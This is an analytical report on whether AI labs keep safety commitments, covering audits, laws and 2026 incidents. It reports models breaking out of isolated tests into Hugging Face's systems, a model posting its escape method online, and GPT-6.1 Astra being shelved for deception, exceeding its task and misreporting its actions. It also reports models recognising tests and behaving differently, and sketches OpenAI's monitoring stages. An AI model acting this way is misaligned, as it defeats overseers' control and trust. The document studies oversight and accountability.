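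OpenAI's new internal monitoring adds about 20% overhead and works in stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

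In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra's customers, the drawback is mostly inconvenience. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but did not say how often.

### The promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects from safety testing to research on climate change. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator where they found evidence, in what it had published by the end of 2024, that it had kept its promise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and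 the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The table shows some of the promises that companies kept most and least often.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 |
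| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share nonpublic safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks the commitment names | 2 |
| Give safety teams adequate resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its other results. The other five companies scored at most 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 21%.

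Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so they could not distinguish a promise kept in private from a broken one. They acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Every company described what its models can do, which is also good advertising, while only Anthropic mentioned a program for detecting threats from insiders. Companies may have kept the inexpensive, visible promises and neglected the others, or they may have kept the others without publishing evidence. Some companies also had few model weights to protect, because they mostly don't develop models.

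The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. Secrecy can't explain these low scores, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it.

Companies did much better at labeling AI-generated images and audio to show where they came from, although this takes real engineering. The eight companies whose models produce images or audio averaged 84%. The overall average is higher, at 92%, because companies that make neither mostly passed automatically. Six of the eight help run an organization that develops a common technical standard for these labels, so they could share the work and none had to go first. How easily companies can coordinate may therefore matter as much as how hard a promise is to keep or how visible it is.

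The study covered only companies that had signed the commitments, so it can't show what signing changed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies report on their progress, for example six months after making a commitment, and explain whether the commitment changed what they did.

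### OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026

The most expensive safety decisions that outsiders can examine are OpenAI's, because the company published several accounts of them as they happened.

- July: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI suspends research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet.
- August 7: OpenAI says Astra may have reached its Critical threshold for hacking, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security requirements.
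- August 18: OpenAI discloses that it stopped one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run is still on hold.
- August 28: OpenAI restarts the large run.
- September 1: OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and concludes that Astra's safeguards are good enough for release.
- September 28: OpenAI confirms that it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version.

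The framework was clearly relevant to the decision of August 7. The version OpenAI published in April 2025 requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt could be very short, since it ends once the safeguards are specified, even if they aren't yet in place. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned about Astra and listed stricter controls one day after the company had concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating.

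OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of the new controls, but the pause lasted longer than the text strictly required. On August 18, a significant amount of the work was still on hold. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not done so.

OpenAI says it paused the training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to strengthen the systems in which it trains its models. Under the framework, OpenAI should review its safeguards if there is evidence they aren't working, but the review doesn't have to include a pause.

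Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had also gained unauthorized access during tests, but they had internet access by accident, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of an isolated environment. Both labs had a safety framework, so having one can't explain much of the difference in their responses. OpenAI, which paused, also had shorter system cards and a weaker reputation for caution.

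OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. In September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A lab short of computing power gives up less by training more slowly. But this shortage followed Astra's release, so it is a poor explanation for what OpenAI did in July and August.

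In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading lab would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of this kind of policy. OpenAI's actions over the summer are little evidence against his view. Its framework set a threshold and gave the company a reason to announce that Astra might have crossed it, but the general stop in training was short and followed a break-in.

### The model OpenAI shelved

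OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

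Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI money. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October, and that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI may have lost only a month or so of sales from a better model, along with whatever it had spent on the cancelled one.

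OpenAI's published standards can have played only a small part. The framework's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research, but not deception. The framework does list "sufficiently minimal" signs of behavior like deception as one argument OpenAI might use to show that a dangerous model is safe. It also requires safeguards on highly capable models to withstand any tendency the models have to undermine them. These passages probably applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, since its predecessor was Critical for hacking. But the framework doesn't specify how much deception is too much, so OpenAI could have released the model without visibly breaking a rule.

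OpenAI seems to have changed its practice first and its documents later. It was still rewriting its framework when it confirmed that it had shelved the model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing among its safeguards for models in internal use. If a lab writes its rules to match what it already does, its conduct will agree with those rules even if they have no effect.

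It is also unclear how far the decision went against OpenAI's commercial interest. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and another break-in so soon after the first could have been very damaging. Even a careless lab might have held this model back for a few weeks, though it could instead have released the model with a warning, or trained it to do better on those two tests without fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made the decision to impress outsiders, though it may have cooperated with the newspaper. The episode is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release, but it provides little evidence about whether its public commitments can.

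### Late and missing cards

Labs have also published documents late, or not at all, that would have taken little work to write. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its six-page model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

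The labs had some excuses. Google had labeled its release experimental. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, so OpenAI may have kept its word, since the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the leading ones of the time or, in a later version, than the company's own best model. But a card that comes out weeks after a model can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime, and Google was among the first companies to promise the White House that it would report on its models' abilities and limits.

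These cases make it harder to separate promises that are easy to keep from those that are hard to keep. A lab can write six pages quickly, but to have them ready on launch day, it may have to delay the launch until the tests are finished. When rivals release new models every few weeks, even a short delay can set a lab back. A lab may therefore generally keep its promise to publish safety information but break it for its most important release.

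### What earlier documents said about break-ins

The incidents of 2026 are a useful check on the labs' documents because models took unauthorized actions during tests. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta reported similar behavior. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cybersecurity tests, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others by Mythos 5.

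OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of such behavior in some earlier documents. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that a model able to bypass isolation and monitoring could make it harder for the company to track every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for hacking, the level below Critical. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview described an early version that broke out of an isolated environment when a tester asked it to, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic's June card included the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was more likely than older models to compromise safety research.

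Together, these passages showed that such models could escape from a test and sometimes did more than anyone had asked. The summaries were more reassuring, and Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models above "very low" only after the incidents. The earlier rating wasn't strictly wrong, since a break-in at one company is not a catastrophe, but it gave other companies little reason to expect a break-in.

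Cards also reveal little about this kind of danger because they mostly describe a model as customers will use it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The weakness was in the company's research systems. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run and test in which a model could use tools, even though its framework had described the danger more than a year earlier.

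After the break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation involved. A model could either work on the task or attack the security systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, tried to attack them in 56% of simulated runs. If runs were independent, five would have had a more than 98% chance of showing this behavior at least once. OpenAI could have found it before the break-in with only a few runs if someone had thought to build the test.

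Astra made no such attempts, and OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date. Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved the next version, partly because it went beyond its assigned tasks. A good result for one model therefore did little to predict how its successor would behave. OpenAI probably paid so much attention to this behavior because of the break-in. If so, the incident affected its release decisions more than anything it had promised beforehand.

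## What audits and legal minimums can add

Outside rules might push labs to act before an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but only if the rules change what a lab gains by being careful or by only seeming careful. Most proposals combine legal minimums, audits, fixed reporting formats and penalties for false statements. Each serves a different purpose in the models of signaling and competition.

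### What each remedy changes

A legal minimum has the most effect on the lab that cares least about its reputation for safety. In the two-lab contest described earlier, one lab values that reputation at 100 and spends 16 on it, while the other values it at 25 and spends 4. If a law makes both spend at least 10, the second lab raises its spending to 10, and the first raises its own to about 22 because its rival is now closer behind. The second lab goes from a net gain of 1 to a loss of about 2, so it would not have agreed to the minimum voluntarily. The public gains if the law requires better security, which lowers risk, but not if it requires only longer documents, which force labs to spend more without lowering risk.

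Audits work on lies. Suppose a careless lab can gain 100 by claiming a safeguard it doesn't have, and an auditor has some chance of exposing the claim. If that happens, the lab gains nothing and pays a penalty. The lie stops paying when the penalty exceeds this amount:

gain from the lie × (chance of escape ÷ chance of detection)

With a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above 100 is enough to deter lying. If the auditor detects only one lie in five, the penalty has to exceed 400. A ban on false statements therefore does little unless someone can detect them. An honest lab pays nothing unless the auditor makes a mistake, so an audit creates the difference in costs that Spence's model requires.

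A fixed reporting format helps readers compare labs. Suppose one lab's model is truly 5 points better than another's at resisting attacks, but each lab's choice of test settings typically moves its own score by 10 points in either direction. A reader who trusts the higher score will pick the better model about 64% of the time. If common settings reduce that variation to 2 points, the reader will be right about 96% of the time. A fixed format also exposes omissions, because a skipped test leaves a visible blank. The STREAM standard is one attempt at such a format for biology tests.

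Labs also keep some results private because publishing them would help rivals or attackers. Brundage suggests using neutral auditors, who can confirm a claim without publishing the evidence for it, and passing laws that make every company disclose the same facts, so that none takes the commercial risk of disclosing first.

### Why enforceable promises may be weaker

Penalties for broken promises can help readers tell careful labs from careless ones, but penalties that are too large discourage even careful labs from making promises. Suppose that promising to have a safeguard ready by launch is worth 10 to a lab's reputation, and that a careful lab has a 90% chance of keeping the promise while a careless lab has a 50% chance. If the penalty for breaking it is 50, the careful lab expects to lose 5 and makes the promise, while the careless lab expects to lose 25 and doesn't. Both labs would promise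 if the penalty were below 20, and neither would if it were above 100.

Lawmakers don't know where that range lies, and labs can avoid the problem by changing the wording. A promise to take "appropriate measures" may earn most of the same goodwill, and a court would have trouble finding that a lab had broken it. An enforceable promise is better evidence than an unenforceable one with the same wording, but labs might choose vaguer wording once their promises are enforceable.

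### Promises without audits in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a program called Responsible Care and required its roughly 180 member firms to take part.

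*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a program that has a lot in common with safety frameworks. The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. In principle, a company could have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The program lacked sanctions partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

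King and Lenox warn that a shared code can become a "smoke screen." Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in their own ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A shared code makes the companies look alike, a pooling outcome, and gives them some protection after an accident because they can say they followed accepted practice.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in one comparison that members of the program reduced pollution more slowly than other companies. Another comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between plants, found no clear effect. They thought these results left the question open because few plants had joined or left the program during the study and the production data were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might record the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

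Their own study followed 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. Air pollution, weighted by toxicity and relative to the size of a plant's workforce, fell by 11.8% a year at participants' plants and by 2.6% at others. Companies chose whether to join, so this difference alone doesn't show that the program worked. The researchers therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure to clean up a factory in New Jersey gives the whole company a reason to join, but doesn't directly reduce pollution at its factory in Louisiana.

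The program's apparent benefit disappeared in this comparison of similar plants. In several versions of the analysis, participation raised this measure of air pollution by 7–9%, enough to cancel about a year of the average plant's progress. A small group of plants improved because of the program, but a much larger group got worse.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes. Its defenders pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Michael Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

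This evidence applies fairly well to the frameworks that labs promised in Seoul, which also let each company set its own thresholds and judge its own performance. Researchers could discover that the chemical industry's program wasn't working because American law required plants to report their emissions every year. Nobody collects a comparable figure for AI labs, which makes the AI case worse. However, a few large labs can cooperate more easily than 180 firms, which should help.

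The American nuclear industry's self-regulation had stronger backing, because its association could rely on the government regulator's enforcement power and didn't need its own. King and Lenox report that the association twice gave its assessment of a member to the regulator, which then inspected the member. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

### Outside certificates

ISO 14001, an international standard, requires an organization to have a system for managing its effects on the environment, but it sets no limit on pollution. An outside certifier regularly inspects the system. The organization picks and pays the certifier, and doesn't have to publish the findings.

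Even this fairly weak check seems to have helped. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities complied better with the law, even after the researchers adjusted for facilities choosing whether to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the standard's good reputation made the extra effort worthwhile.

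Those facilities already faced legal limits on pollution and government inspectors who enforced them, so the certificate helped companies meet requirements set by others. AI labs have few such limits to meet. Anthropic was certified in January 2025 under ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI. That certificate covers how the company organizes its work and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

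### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, conducted with the regulator.

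About half of the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (fine soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with much of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

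These figures show how much information an audit can lose when the company under review pays for it. Suppose the old auditors passed every plant that met the limit. Of 100 plants, 41 met the limit and 93 passed, so a plant that passed had only a 44% chance of having met it, compared with 41% for all plants. If the new rules removed 80% of the false passes, about 51 plants would pass, and each would have an 80% chance of having met the limit.

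The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Paying auditors independently without repeating their measurements might have achieved much less. Plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could punish the worst offenders.

Labs could easily copy some of this by paying into a common fund and having an independent body assign auditors from an approved list. Repeat measurements would be harder. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney in an afternoon, but a second team might need weeks to repeat a lab's tests. Much of an AI audit is also judgment, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, and two honest auditors could disagree. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier lab, and many of them have worked for one or hope to.

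### What the law requires now

The new AI laws mostly require labs to publish information and report incidents. The table covers the duties that apply to the largest developers.

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
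| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; keep models secure | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

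The European code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though it must still obey the Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. California doesn't require outside evaluations, but labs must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

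The most unusual feature of California's law is that a lab writes its own framework and must then legally follow it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects certain safety employees who report dangers, which should raise the chance of detection, though it doesn't pay them as Brundage's proposal would.

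The state's fines are small. If it has a 50% chance of detecting a false statement, a fine of $1 million deters only lies worth less than $1 million to the lab. Launching a leading model a few days early could easily be worth more. A European fine of 3% of revenue could matter much more, since it would be $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year. But the European Commission has been able to impose such fines only since August, so labs don't yet know how strict it will be.

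New York's law shows how a legal minimum can be weakened before it takes effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's. The amended law requires a lab to describe its safeguards but sets almost no standard for how good they must be.

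Labs' documents have changed in response to these laws. The figures for deaths and damage in Anthropic's compliance framework match California's definition of catastrophic risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep a separate framework for their legal duties.

This is roughly what we would expect if labs write enforceable promises more cautiously. A lab with two documents has good reason to put its most cautious wording in the one a state can enforce. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's law took effect. That timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite seven months before the governor signed the law.

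### Claims to investors

Anthropic took on a further risk when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the company's registration documents without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements elsewhere, such as in a system card, investors generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

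Investors have sued companies over safety claims before. In 2010 an explosion at a coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 people. Massey had promoted its safety record to investors, who sued when the share price fell. The company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million to settle.

Under American law, a company that reports a false accident rate can be liable, while one that calls safety its highest priority often isn't, because courts assume that investors don't rely on such general language. This gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises.

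It also gives them a reason to include frightening warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The warning helps protect the company from a later complaint that it hid the danger. A careless lab's lawyers would have recommended it too, so it is poor evidence of care. Courts have been less forgiving when a company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility, which could matter for a lab that knows its models have broken into other companies' systems.

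Google's parent company and Meta have faced this kind of liability for years, and neither publishes the longest or most candid safety documents. But model safety is a small part of what their investors are buying, and Anthropic's investors have much more reason to care about it. This law also compensates only shareholders, for a fall in the share price, and not other people whom a model harms.

People harmed by a lab's AI might be able to sue for negligence. Courts judge negligence partly by what similar companies usually do, so voluntary commitments can become a legal standard, as Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. If most labs run classifiers against weapons requests, a lab without them will find it harder to claim it took reasonable care. A promise by a few careful labs can thus raise costs for the others. But labs that foresee this may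 hesitate to make an expensive safeguard common practice.

### The White House accord

The newest commitments in the United States are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

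- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract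 with an auditor.

The last item uses softer language than the rest. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by January 31. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start."

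Each lab will choose its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The accord also doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). An auditor could test only what the lab wanted tested and issue a favorable report, which customers might take as approval of the whole system. The auditor might even have helped design the controls it was reviewing.

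Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose business ties, and state in their reports what they left out. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from rules that favor established firms, but the evidence from Gujarat supports her concern about independence.

Competition between auditors could make things worse. A commentary by another auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. A thorough audit takes longer, costs more and finds more problems, so a lab that doesn't want one can hire a less thorough auditor. Labs' competition to look careful would then lead auditors to compete by being lenient.

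A lab could still signal that it is careful by hiring a strict auditor, because a careful lab has less to fear from one than a careless lab does. But this works only if outsiders know which auditors are strict and can see their conclusions. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

Federal officials review frontier models under a framework that grew out of a June 2 executive order. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to publish that framework and describes a confidential process in which the government gets priority access to the models. Such reviews can stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model if officials are willing to object, but because they are confidential, they don't help customers or recruits tell one lab from another.

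### The Paris Call and a standards body

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

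The promise to test commits a company to very little, because the company can decide that testing isn't appropriate. Sharing alerts may be more useful, because a lab that learns how another lab's model escaped from a test can check its own systems for the same weakness. Labs therefore have some reason to keep the promise to share alerts even if nobody enforces it.

Labs have also discussed a permanent body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed one in July similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing the idea in September.

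FINRA is a private organization, but securities firms that deal with the public generally have to join it. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. Responsible Care had none of these powers in practice. An AI standards body that labs could leave whenever they disliked a result would be closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA.

Other proposals would put outsiders inside the labs. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require labs to include outside evaluators in their development process. Amodei has called for evaluators with "employee-like access" who could check whether a company follows its own safety commitments. These evaluators could see decisions that aren't reported in system cards, though they might also come to share the labs' views.

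Elon Musk suggested that the leading labs, including several Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill to find flaws and no wish to be lenient. But they would also gain from exaggerating what they found, and labs would be reluctant to show competitors their best work.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behavior by themselves. She wants common ways to measure safety, a route for reporting failures to outsiders, and a duty to fix what testers find. Without these, she warned, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise." Gujarat's experience is consistent with this, since honest reports went to a regulator that could act on them.

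### What outside reviewers see today

Outsiders already review labs, mostly by invitation. In 2025 METR reviewed an early Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic let METR see the full text, including passages it withheld from the public. METR published its own view, agreeing that the risk was very low but criticizing parts of the reasoning. The criticism made the agreement more believable, because readers can't easily tell a reviewer who only praises a lab from one who didn't look closely.

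The table compares these arrangements with Gujarat's improved system.

| Arrangement | Who picks the outsider | What the outsider sees | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, improved system | Random assignment | The plant's pollution | The regulator |
| METR's 2025 review | Anthropic | The full report | The public |
| European code of practice | The lab, within rules on qualifications | The model, with enough access to test it properly | The AI Office |
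| California's law | The lab, if it uses anyone | Whatever the lab agrees to show | The public, in the lab's summary |
| White House accord | The lab | The lab's controls, to an extent not yet settled | The lab's board |

In all of the AI arrangements, the lab still chooses the outsider. METR's review came closest to giving the public an independent opinion, but Anthropic was not legally required to invite METR and could choose not to invite it again.

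Better access also has limits when the model itself can affect the result. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to labs' voluntary commitments. The sentencing software is a trade secret, so a court could solve much of the problem by ordering the company to disclose how it works. Recent frontier models can recognize a test and change their behavior, and Rost argues that even full access to a model and its training records doesn't solve that. Rost rated all six cases alone and acknowledges that labs' voluntary commitments may look weak because they are poorly designed rather than because the models are so capable.

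The same problem has occurred with cars. Brundage mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected an official test and cut exhaust emissions until the test ended. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI auditor could similarly study records of how a model behaves in real work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

Auditors can also check the lab's conduct, including whether monitors were running, whether staff raised objections and whether managers overruled them. These checks don't depend on how the models behave during tests. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found the gaps in its monitoring before the break-in.
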